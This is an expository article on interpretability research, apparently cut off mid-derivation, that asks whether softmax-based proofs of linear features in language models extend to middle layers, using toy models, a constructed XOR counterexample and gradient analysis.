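# Does the softmax output explain linear features in a language model's middle layers?

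## Linear features, the residual stream and the output layer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. For each token in the text, the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it layer by layer before making its prediction.

Many concepts that people recognise correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For instance, a researcher can estimate how positive a film review is by computing the dot product of the vector at the review's last token with a fixed vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Adding a fixed vector can also make the model's output more positive. A concept that behaves like this is called a linear feature. Not every concept is a linear feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee,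 Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

Nobody designed linear features into language models, so their presence needs explaining. The best-known mathematical explanation starts from the softmax, the function at the end of the network that turns scores into probabilities. But much of the practical work with linear features uses layers much earlier in the network, and it is not obvious that the explanation applies there.

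### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Suppose the text so far is "Long live the". To process the last token, "the", the model first looks it up in the input embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary token. This vector is the starting point for the layers, of which there are typically several dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions (here "Long" and "live"), and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP), which works on one position at a time. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

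Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the hidden state after layer l as a plain sum:

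h(l) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + [A(2) + M(2)] + … + [A(l) + M(l)]

Here h(0) is the input embedding, and A(k) and M(k) are the vectors that the attention block and the feed-forward block of layer k add at this position. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they take in.

The formula leaves out the normalisation that the network applies to the hidden state before each block. Roughly, this step divides the vector by a measure of its own size. Barez and colleagues drop it from their notation because, for any single input, it is close to an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector), though the scaling factor changes from one input to the next.

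After the last layer, L, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the hidden state with a token's row is that token's logit, an unnormalised score. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one.

Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not undo the input embedding. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers, only the two matrices. The best such a model can do is predict the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". The input embedding therefore has to represent the current token, and the unembedding matrix has to pick out the next one. Some models use one matrix for both jobs, and others train two separate ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings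 Towards the Output Space* (2026) examines the effects of this choice.

### The log-odds of two tokens

Write h for the final hidden state after normalisation, u(y) for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token y, and Z for the softmax total over the whole vocabulary. Then:

P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Z

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = h · [u(queen) − u(king)]

Z cancels because it is the same for both tokens. The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The second line shows that this equals the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector, the difference between the "queen" and "king" rows of the unembedding matrix.

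For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, with u(queen) = (2, 1), u(king) = (2, −1) and, for an unrelated word, u(table) = (−1, 0). If the hidden state after "Long live the" is h = (3, −0.5), the logits are 5.5 for "queen", 6.5 for "king" and −3 for "table". The softmax then gives "king" a probability of about 0.73, "queen" about 0.27 and "table" almost zero. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are 5.5 − 6.5 = −1. The shortcut gives the same answer, since u(queen) − u(king) = (0, 2) and its dot product with h is −1.

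Only the second entry of h affects the log-odds for this pair. If the first entry rises from 3 to 5, both logits rise by 4 and the log-odds stay at −1. If the second entry rises by 1, to 0.5, the log-odds become +1 and "queen" becomes more likely than "king". The second axis is a royal-gender direction in this toy model solely because of the unembedding matrix. The derivation doesn't depend on how the network computed h, so the identity is exact for any network that ends in this way, trained or not.

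The final hidden state is the hidden state h(l) at some middle layer l plus everything that later layers add. Ignoring the final normalisation, the log-odds are therefore the dot product of h(l) with the difference vector plus the dot product of the later additions with the same vector. Suppose the middle-layer state is (1, 0.4) and the later layers add (2, −0.9), which again makes (3, −0.5). The middle-layer state contributes +0.8, which favours "queen", but the later layers contribute −1.8, so "king" is more likely.

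The first of these terms is linear in the middle-layer state. The second generally is not, because the later additions depend on that state through attention, normalisation and the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward blocks. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, illustrates this with an intervention. If a researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state at one layer, the hidden state ten layers later does not necessarily shift by v, or by any simple function of v, because every block in between receives a different input and returns a different output. According to the note, added vectors often do carry through to later layers in a useful way, but this is an empirical finding and the architecture does not guarantee it. The note claims strict linearity only at the last layer, where predictions are log-linear.

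Much of the apparent disagreement with Elhage and colleagues, who describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", is about which quantities are linear in which others. A hidden state is the sum of the layers' contributions, but those contributions are not linear functions of one another. It also matters that Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and that they ignored normalisation. According to the note, feed-forward blocks and normalisation are the two main sources of nonlinearity.

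### Three senses of "linear feature"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) sorted researchers' different uses of "linear representation" into three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

In one sense, a concept is linear when the vectors for any two words that differ only in that concept always differ in the same direction. For example, the difference between "queen" and "king" should point the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man". This condition holds exactly if the toy model above also has u(woman) = (1, 1) and u(man) = (1, −1).

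In another sense, a concept is linear when it can be measured by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three models true and false answers to questions, took the hidden state at each answer's last token from a layer slightly before the middle of the network, and computed a direction that separates the two groups. They did the same for positive and negative reviews. On held-out examples, the best directions scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time.

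In the remaining sense, based on intervention, a concept is linear when adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, changes that concept without changing others. Park and colleagues took the final hidden state that the model LLaMA-2 produces for "Long live the", where "king" is the most likely next word, and added growing multiples of a male-to-female vector. "Queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

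These senses can pick out different vectors, as the toy model shows. The direction that measures "queen" against "king" is (0, 2). Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2. Adding (4, 1) does the same, but also makes both royal words more likely relative to "table". Any number of steering vectors can therefore match one probe, and some of them have side effects. A probe can also pick up whatever happens to go along with its concept in the training examples. Park and colleagues imagine a collection of texts in which the French ones are mostly about men, so a probe trained on the collection mixes language with gender.

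Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the best directions for probing and steering differ in real models. A natural steering vector is the mean difference, the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it. A good probe starts from the same difference but gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a great deal, because that variation makes the concept harder to detect. They built a series of directions running from this kind of probe to the mean difference, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, while for sentiment it did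 about as well. The study covered only three models and two concepts, but one unusual layer is unlikely to explain the pattern.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a more drastic failure, in which adding an accurate probe's weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The effect appeared at that layer but faded within a few more. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output.

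### Theory at the last layer, practice in the middle

The log-odds identity relates two tokens, so extending it to concepts takes further argument. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, and Park and colleagues provide this argument in theorems about when concepts have their own directions. Both start from the softmax formula, and so from the final hidden state. Park and colleagues state explicitly that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers.

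Linear features seem to work best in the intermediate layers, according to evidence collected in a survey by Lee and colleagues. For sentiment and for making text less toxic, both probing and steering work best in the middle of the network and weaken towards the end. In one comparison that covered refusal, flattery, truthfulness and other behaviours in a 28-layer model, the 15th layer gave the best results. Researchers have most often found features with a nonlinear shape, such as a spiral, in the last layer, which is the only layer the softmax theory covers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

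The best layers for probing and steering tend to be in the middle of the network, but not always. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, calls the middle layer the standard heuristic for steering, but reports two small models in which steering at the middle layer had no effect and steering at another layer worked. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three omni-modal models, which handle other media besides text. Probes did best at layers ranging from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, and steering worked best between 48% and 74%. Most of these layers are still well before the output, so a theorem about the output does not by itself apply to them.

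Discussions of this gap can easily confuse claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that a given layer has a direction for some concept. An accurate probe is enough to support this, although Lee and colleagues stress that a probe alone cannot show that the rest of the network uses the information.

A stronger claim is that the output layer uses this same direction. The two can be compared because all layers add to one running vector, so a direction from layer 14 and a difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix have the same number of entries in the same coordinates. Finding a good probe at layer 14 does not show whether the two directions agree.

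An even stronger claim is that the concept is linear in the middle layers because the network ends in a softmax. Comparing the concept's direction in the middle layers with its direction in the output layer would not settle this. The two could match because both reflect some regularity in the training text, and they could differ even if the claim is true, because later layers could rotate the direction before it reaches the output.

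There are three competing views on linear features in the middle layers. The first is that the proof covers only the final layer, so linearity in earlier layers needs its own explanation. The second is that earlier layers inherit linearity from the output through the additive residual stream; in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), even layers with random weights passed the output's readout vectors back almost unchanged. The third is that the cause lies inside the network, where every attention and feed-forward block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so the next block can easily retrieve a concept stored along a direction. Lee and colleagues trace this retrieval idea to 2023 and call it largely speculative.

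## What the log-odds proof establishes, and the view that it stops at the final layer

Many pairs of tokens differ in a concept such as gender, but the log-odds identity alone does not imply that the difference between the "queen" and "king" rows of the unembedding matrix points the same way as the difference between the "woman" and "man" rows. Park and colleagues (2024) assume that these differences point the same way and work out what follows for probing and steering. Jiang and colleagues (2024) look for conditions under which training on next-token prediction makes the differences point the same way. Both papers describe a model only by its final hidden states and its unembedding matrix, which is why some researchers hold that the proof applies only to the final layer.

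### From word pairs to a probe

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable with two values, such as male and female. The text so far influences the variable, and the variable influences the next word. Each concept has a set of word pairs that differ only in the concept's value, such as "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and "actor" and "actress" for gender. They also assume that the next word determines the value, so if the model produces "king", the value is male.

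A concept has a direction in the output layer if there is a single vector v such that, for every pair,

u(second word) − u(first word) = α v

Here u(y) is again the row of the unembedding matrix for token y, and α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. Now suppose that the next word is one of the two words in a pair, and let h be any final hidden state. Theorem 2.2 is then:

log [P(second word) / P(first word)] = h · [u(second word) − u(first word)] = α (h · v)

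The proof applies the softmax identity and then substitutes the definition of v. The same vector v therefore works as a linear probe for gender whether the choice is between "king" and "queen" or between "roi" and "reine", and only the strength α changes. The theorem assumes the parallel rows, so it does not explain where they come from.

Steering one concept without affecting others requires a further condition. Language and gender, for example, can vary independently, since all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). Park and colleagues require a steering vector w for gender to have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. By their Theorem 2.5, adding a positive multiple of w to the final hidden state then makes the female word in each pair more likely relative to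 the male one, and doesn't change the odds within the pairs for those other concepts.

For example, suppose the probe directions are (0, 1) for gender and (1, 1) for royalty. Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state raises both gender and royalty, because (0, 1) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (−1, 1) raises gender and leaves royalty unchanged. So the probe's direction can be the wrong vector to add if the goal is to change one feature alone, even in the final layer, where the theory is exact.

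The model's predictions do not determine the angles between these vectors. Multiplying the first entry of every unembedding row by ten and dividing the first entry of every final hidden state by ten would leave every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. This change would keep parallel vectors parallel but could alter the angle between perpendicular ones. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how the entries vary together across the vocabulary. Multiplying a probe direction by the inverse of this matrix gives the steering vector.

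### Why the word pairs might line up

Jiang and colleagues try to derive the parallel differences from a simplified model of language. It has a fixed number of concepts, each with two values, and every combination of values has its own token. With gender and royalty as the only concepts, the four tokens could be "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The probability of the next token depends only on the concepts the context settles. The model has a vector f(d) for each kind of context d and a vector g(y) for each token y, and it applies a softmax to their dot products.

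Theorem 3 (Theorem 3.2 in the conference version) applies to one concept at a time. For gender, its condition is that in every context that leaves gender open, the learned log-odds of the male word against the female word equal log [P(male) / P(female)], whatever the pair. If male words make up 60% of the total, the log-odds are about 0.4 for both "king" against "queen" and "man" against "woman". Under this condition, the difference vectors of all pairs are parallel once projected onto the span (the set of all weighted sums) of the vectors for contexts that leave gender open.

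The proof again begins with the softmax identity. For any context d that leaves gender open,

f(d) · [g(king) − g(queen)] = log [P(king | d) / P(queen | d)] = log [P(male) / P(female)]

The right-hand side does not depend on royalty, so the same equation holds with "man" and "woman" in place of "king" and "queen". The two difference vectors therefore have the same dot product with each of these context vectors. These dot products determine a vector's projection onto their span, so the two difference vectors have the same projection.

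Suppose one context makes clear that the person is royal and has the vector (3, −0.2), and another makes clear that the person is a commoner and has the vector (−3, −0.2). Both leave gender open. If the log-odds must be 0.4 in both, a difference vector (p, q) must satisfy 3p − 0.2q = 0.4 and −3p − 0.2q = 0.4. The only solution is (0, −2), so the male-minus-female difference must be (0, −2) for every pair.

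The theorem is narrow. If male and female words are equally likely, log [P(male) / P(female)] is zero, every projected difference is the zero vector, and the theorem doesn't establish a gender direction. The projection also removes any part of the difference vectors that matters only in contexts that settle gender. Jiang and colleagues exclude this part because one word of each pair has probability zero in those contexts, which makes the log-odds infinite.

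They note that the condition holds when all concepts are independent of one another in the training text. Strictly, independence guarantees it only in contexts compatible with the pair of words. If the context establishes that the person is a commoner, "king" and "queen" both have a true probability of zero, so the true distribution does not determine the ratio between them, but the theorem still requires the learned ratio to be right.

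Concepts in real text are often dependent. For example, kings might outnumber queens in texts about monarchs while men and women are equally common elsewhere. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case (Theorem 10). If a concept depends directly on k others, its projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions. With one other concept, the differences lie in a plane. With ten, the bound is 1,024 dimensions, a quarter of the 4,096 in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, so it is little evidence of linearity.

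### The effect of gradient descent

Jiang and colleagues offer another argument, based on gradient descent, that does not require matching log-odds. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers in the direction that reduces its error. Suppose the context makes it certain that the next word is female, so "king" has a true probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing up the log-odds of "queen" against "king", and the vectors keep growing. Eventually, the direction in which they grow outweighs the direction in which they started.

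Theorem 4 isolates this process for one concept. It involves two contexts, one that settles only that the word is female, with vector f(1), and one that settles only that it is male, with vector f(0). Training leaves these two vectors fixed and adjusts the difference Δ between the female and male token vectors in each pair. The loss for each pair is

exp(−Δ · f(1)) + exp(Δ · f(0))

This is small when Δ has a large positive dot product with f(1) and a large negative one with f(0), so each pair amounts to a small classification problem. An earlier result about gradient descent shows that the direction of Δ converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. This direction is the same for every pair because every pair involves the same two contexts. For example, if f(1) = (1, 1) and f(0) = (−1, 1), the direction of every Δ converges to (1, 0), whatever its initial value.

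In Theorem 5, the context vectors also change during training. If all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the token differences and f(1) − f(0), the difference between the two context vectors, converge to the same direction. High-dimensional vectors with random starting values are nearly perpendicular, so the assumption is plausible, and Jiang and colleagues' simulations suggest that it is unnecessary.

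Both theorems leave out most of what a language model has to learn. They cover one concept and two contexts, with no other tokens competing for probability, and describe the limit as training continues indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues present this setting as one subproblem within next-token prediction. They argue that it matters because probabilities near zero require the largest logit differences and so influence the directions most. This is a reasonable heuristic, but they did not prove that the result holds when a model learns everything at once.

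### Tests in simulation and in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on data that fit their assumptions. They generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts, sampled combinations of values, hid some values at random, and trained the context and token vectors to predict the full combination. They compared the difference vectors for each concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

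| Simulation | Among token differences | Among context differences | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 concepts, all combinations | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 | 0.973–0.990 |
| Same, with the Adam optimiser | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 | 0.926–0.983 |
| 10 concepts, contexts from at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations without a token | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
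| 12 concepts, some combinations without a token | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

In the complete simulations, the concepts depended on one another and their probabilities were close to one half (between 0.3 and 0.7). Theorem 3 establishes little under these conditions, so the near-perfect alignment probably comes from gradient descent. Jiang and colleagues cite this as a reason to look beyond log-odds. The simulations in the last two rows are closer to real language, in which most combinations of concepts have no word of their own. Their context differences align much less well, which Jiang and colleagues suggest may be due to too little training or the extra zero probabilities.

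They also looked for the predicted alignment in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so they used the Winograd schema, a set of sentence pairs in which changing a word or two changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In one pair, a truck zooms past a bus "because it was going so fast" or "so slow". They compared the difference between the two context vectors with the difference between the unembedding rows of the words that changed. The average cosine was 0.042 when both differences came from the same sentence pair and 0.011 when they came from different pairs. The highest value for a single sentence pair was 0.161.

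The matching average is higher, as the theory predicts, but far below the simulated values. By comparison, the cosine of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Some individual comparisons with broader concepts were higher. For example, the difference between a table being "too wide" and "too narrow" for a doorway had a cosine of 0.309 with the small-to-big direction. Translated sentences gave a similar pattern, with the French-to-Spanish context difference closer to the French-to-Spanish word direction, and to those of related language pairs, than to unrelated concepts. These results support only a tendency towards alignment in the final layer.

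Park and colleagues found clearer evidence in the unembedding matrix of the same model. They tested 27 concepts, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. For every pair, they measured how far the difference between its two word vectors pointed along the average difference of the other pairs, and compared this with 100,000 random pairs. The concept's pairs stood out from the random ones for 26 of the concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

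A direction estimated from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. This tests the theory because the hidden states came from running text and the direction came only from the unembedding matrix. The steering test is weaker evidence about the network. Adding a male-to-female vector turned "king" into "queen" without changing the odds of "King" against "king", as the theory predicts. But adding a fixed vector just before the softmax shifts a given pair's log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, however the network computed the hidden state, so the test checks the geometry of the unembedding rows.

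Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular under Park and colleagues' measure of angle, as they expected for concepts that vary independently. Lee and colleagues point to later work that weakens this finding, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can make directions nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not independent.

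### Where the layers drop out

All of these results represent the context as a single vector that is fed to the softmax. In Park and colleagues' formula, the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where γ(y) is the word's unembedding row and λ(x) is the final hidden state for the context x. The function λ includes the input embedding and every layer of the network. Their theorems hold for any value of λ(x), so they do not depend on how the network computes it. Park and colleagues write that they "do not address interpretability of either model parameters, nor the activations of intermediate layers", and leave the extension to future work.

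Jiang and colleagues go further in removing depth. Their context vectors come from a lookup table with one vector for each possible context, and training can adjust each vector independently. The model has seven concepts and 128 tokens. A context can settle each concept either way or leave it open, so there are 2,187 possible contexts. The model has no middle layers in which a concept could be linear or nonlinear.

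The lookup-table assumption does not weaken Theorem 3, which is about the vectors a model ends up with. It matters more for the gradient-descent theorems, which are about how the vectors change during training. A transformer computes its context vectors from shared weights, so it usually cannot change one without changing others. These theorems therefore describe an idealised version of training, even in the final layer.

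Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure "is not specific to the choice of model architecture". This is true of their model, which does not include the architecture. A transformer, a recurrent network and a lookup table that satisfy its assumptions all get the same result at the output. But their conclusion could easily be mistaken for a claim about every layer of every architecture.

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues make the fullest case for limiting the theorems to the final layer. They argue that using the theorems to explain linear features in earlier layers goes beyond what the papers prove. The survey lists more than thirty works that justify linear probes, steering vectors or similar tools by assuming that representations are linear. That justification may not hold if the supporting evidence comes from one layer or concept and the tool is used on another.

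The later layers' contribution to the log-odds is not generally linear in a middle-layer state. To cover middle layers, the proof would need another premise, such as that the later layers together act roughly as an affine map. The mid-network peak in Lee and colleagues' survey also fits poorly with the view that the final layer is the only source of linearity.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe tests, from its use by the rest of the network. The log-odds proof concerns the step from a hidden state to an output. To avoid mixing the two, they propose that any claim about a linear feature should name the model, layer, concept and set of texts, and state whether it is about formation or use. By this standard, Park and colleagues' results about gender in the final layer of LLaMA-2 are evidence about that layer alone.

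Part of the framework still applies at other layers. If a researcher measures a concept by the dot product of a layer's hidden state with a vector v, adding αv to that hidden state raises the measurement by α times the squared length of v. Lee and colleagues use this to connect probing and steering without restricting them to the final layer. However, the same algebra holds for a vector that has nothing to do with any concept, and it lacks the link to the model's predictions that made Theorem 2.2 useful.

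Separately from the restriction on layers, Park and colleagues restrict which concepts they cover, because they need word pairs that differ only in the concept. Lee and colleagues note that this approach does not naturally cover features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the bridge has no opposite to pair it with.

### What equal predictions leave open

If two networks that make the same predictions had to represent concepts in the same way, we could use a proof about the output to learn something about the middle layers. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this question by asking which linear properties two models must share if they give every possible next token the same probability in every context.

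Earlier work showed that if two models make identical predictions, and their vectors have the same number of entries and span the whole space, then their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map. Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions on the vectors. Suppose the final hidden state has three entries and every unembedding row has a zero in the third. Two models can then have completely different values in that entry and still make identical predictions. The predictions determine, up to an invertible linear map, only the parts of the hidden states and of the differences between unembedding rows that contribute to their dot products.

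Models with the same predictions share some linear properties but can differ in others. In one illustration, Marconato and colleagues describe two such models, where the hidden states form parallelograms in one and distorted shapes in the other. In both models, a linear boundary still separates texts for which "yes" is the most likely answer to "Is the text written in English?" from texts for which "no" is. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such a property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

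This result extends the log-odds theory across models, because a linear property of this kind depends on a model's predictions rather than on the particular network that makes them. The theory still covers only the final layer, because Marconato and colleagues allow the function from text to final hidden state to be any function. Two networks that compute this function in completely different ways count as the same model, so the theorem does not constrain the layers in between.

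### A concept that is linear at the output but not one layer earlier

The following small network, constructed here for illustration, makes the gap concrete. Take two binary facts about the text, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other. Let x = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of the two facts is 1. At layer l, the network stores the vector (x, b, 0). The input embedding could provide this vector directly, since it is a table that can hold any vector for each token. The next feed-forward block reads the first two entries and adds the following number to the third:

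x + b − 2 ReLU(x + b − 1)

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The four possible cases show that the result always equals a:

| a | b | State at layer l | x + b | ReLU(x + b − 1) | Third entry after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

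Let the unembedding rows of two tokens be (0, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 0), and ignore normalisation. The log-odds of the first token against the second are 6a, so the tokens are equally likely when a is 0, and the first is about 400 times as likely as the second when a is 1. The identity behind Theorem 2.2 holds exactly, with (0, 0, 1) as the direction for a.

No linear probe can recover a at layer l. A probe would have to score (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) above its threshold, and (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) at or below it. The first pair's scores would then add up to more than twice the threshold, and the second pair's would not. But the two totals must be equal, because the states in each pair add up to (1, 1, 0). A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. The mean difference does worse because it is the zero vector, since the average state is (0.5, 0.5, 0) whether a is 0 or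 1.

Steering with the output's own direction still works at layer l, even though that layer contains no linear trace of a for a probe to find. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the state there raises the log-odds by 6 in every case, because the feed-forward block reads only the first two entries and the added vector stays in the residual stream. The counterexample is therefore about reading the concept, and successful steering with an output direction does not show that the layer already encodes the concept in that direction.

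The example shows what is possible in principle, not what training tends to produce. Real networks have thousands of dimensions and could store a, b and x side by side. Still, Lee and colleagues cite a similar case in a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour is the XOR of who owns it and whose turn it is, so a linear probe can succeed on ownership and fail on colour at the same layer.

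A small change to the constructed network makes the concept a linear at layer l. The layer stores (a, b, 0) instead of (x, b, 0), and the next feed-forward block copies a into the third entry. The two networks give identical predictions, so any theorem about the predictions applies equally to both, yet a linear probe for a at layer l is perfect in the changed network and fails in the original. The log-odds theorems therefore don't imply anything about whether features in middle layers are linear. In the original network, the block after layer l has to be nonlinear, because no affine map can recover a from (x, b, 0). If the later layers of a real model were approximately affine, a concept that is linear at the output could not be hidden in this way.

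## The view that earlier layers inherit linearity from the output

The later layers of a trained model might make only small changes to the residual stream, unlike the nonlinear block in the XOR network. If so, the log-odds theorems would matter for probing and steering in earlier layers.

The best case for this view combines three claims: every layer adds directly to the logits, part of the training signal reaches every layer unchanged, and a concept that is linear at the end of the network is also linear at an earlier layer if the network after that layer is close to affine. Few researchers defend all three together. More often they assume the view without stating it, for example by citing the theorems of Park and colleagues or Jiang and colleagues for support in a paper on middle-layer probes. Lee and colleagues criticise this practice.

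### Every layer adds to the logits

Because the final hidden state is a sum, its dot product with an unembedding row splits into one term per addition. Ignoring the final normalisation,

logit(y) = h(0) · u(y) + [A(1) + M(1)] · u(y) + … + [A(L) + M(L)] · u(y)

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this sum to track how each layer's attention block changes the logit of a particular word. The feed-forward terms split further, because a feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron contributes mv, where v is its fixed output vector and m is its activation on the current input. *Sharing Matters* (2024) shows that adding mv to the residual stream multiplies each token y's unnormalised probability by exp(m v · u(y)).

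In the toy model with u(queen) = (2, 1), u(king) = (2, −1) and u(table) = (−1, 0), a neuron with v = (0, 1) and an activation of 0.5 multiplies the score of "queen" by 1.65 and that of "king" by 0.61, and doesn't change that of "table". Mor Geva and colleagues argued in 2022 that feed-forward blocks build predictions largely in this way, and that the tokens each neuron promotes often share a recognisable concept.

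A layer can therefore directly change the odds of "queen" against "king" only by adding a vector that has a nonzero dot product with the difference between their rows. This favors writing gender along the output's gender direction in early layers as much as in the last one. But the constraint applies only to direct contributions. A layer can also write a vector that has no direct effect on any logit, which a later block then converts into one that does.

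The final normalisation complicates the sum. If it divides the hidden state by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, then the log-odds of "queen" against "king" for the state (3, −0.5) are −0.46 instead of −1. Raising the first entry to 5 has no effect without normalisation, but here it moves the log-odds to −0.28 because it increases the divisor. The divisor is always positive, so the sign of the log-odds cannot change. The direction therefore still separates prompts that favour "queen" from prompts that favour "king", but the size of one layer's contribution depends on what all the other layers have added.

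### The gradient at a middle layer

Adding to the logits does not explain why training would lead middle layers to use the output's directions. The gradient supplies a possible reason. For a single prediction, the loss is −log P(t), where t is the token that actually comes next. Its gradient with respect to the normalised final hidden state is

g = P(1) u(1) + P(2) u(2) + … − u(t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the toy model gives "king" a probability of 0.73 and "queen" 0.27, and the next token turns out to be "queen", then g is approximately 0.73 [u(king) − u(queen)] = (0, −1.46). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it favours changes that push the hidden state towards (0, 1.46), which is the queen-minus-king direction.

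To find the gradient in an earlier layer, write layer k as h(k) = h(k−1) + F(h(k−1)), where F is everything the layer adds. The term h(k−1) on the right is the skip connection, the path that carries the old vector past the layer. Let J(k) be the matrix of F's derivatives, which records how the layer's addition responds to a small change in its input. By the chain rule,

gradient at h(k−1) = gradient at h(k) + J(k)ᵀ × gradient at h(k)

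Here ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. If the gradient at the last layer is g, then two layers down it is

g + J(L)ᵀ g + J(L−1)ᵀ g + J(L−1)ᵀ J(L)ᵀ g

The vector g appears by itself at every depth because the skip connections pass it down unchanged. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) states this for the feed-forward blocks. The gradient for a block's second matrix is a product of the block's activations and the gradient at its output, so each training step adds a multiple of that output gradient to each neuron's output vector. Differences between unembedding rows therefore enter the weights of middle layers directly.

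Normalisation also affects this argument. The final normalisation rescales g and removes the part of it that points along the hidden state. In most current models, the other normalisations sit inside the blocks, so the skip connections bypass them. In models that normalise after each addition, g does not pass through unchanged.

The indirect terms could also outweigh the direct one. Sixteen layers below the output, the expansion has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 terms, only one of which is g. Most of the others may be tiny, though, so the count alone doesn't show that they outweigh g. Katz and colleagues provide some evidence on this by decoding whole gradients, including the indirect terms, into tokens. When they edited the smallest GPT-2 model to answer "Paris" to "Obama grew up in", the gradient decoded to "Paris" at most layers. In the largest GPT-2, the new answer consistently stood out in the gradient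 at a prompt's last token, but it stood out less clearly at other tokens in the first few layers.

This suggests that the output's directions persist through much of the network. However, a token can rank at the extreme of a 50,000-word vocabulary even if its row makes up only a small part of the gradient, so the ranking does not measure how much of the gradient comes from g. Katz and colleagues also studied single edits to trained models, whose unembedding matrices were already fixed. Their results leave open whether gradients in the earliest layers use the same coordinates as the output.

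Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, follow the process from the start of training, in a transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks. The output matrix starts near zero and grows in proportion to B, a table of how often each token directly follows each other token. An attention block's value matrix, which determines what the block copies from earlier positions, receives its gradient through the output matrix. After s small steps of size η, the two are approximately

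output matrix ≈ s η B

value matrix ≈ [s(s − 1)/2] η² Φᵀ Bᵀ

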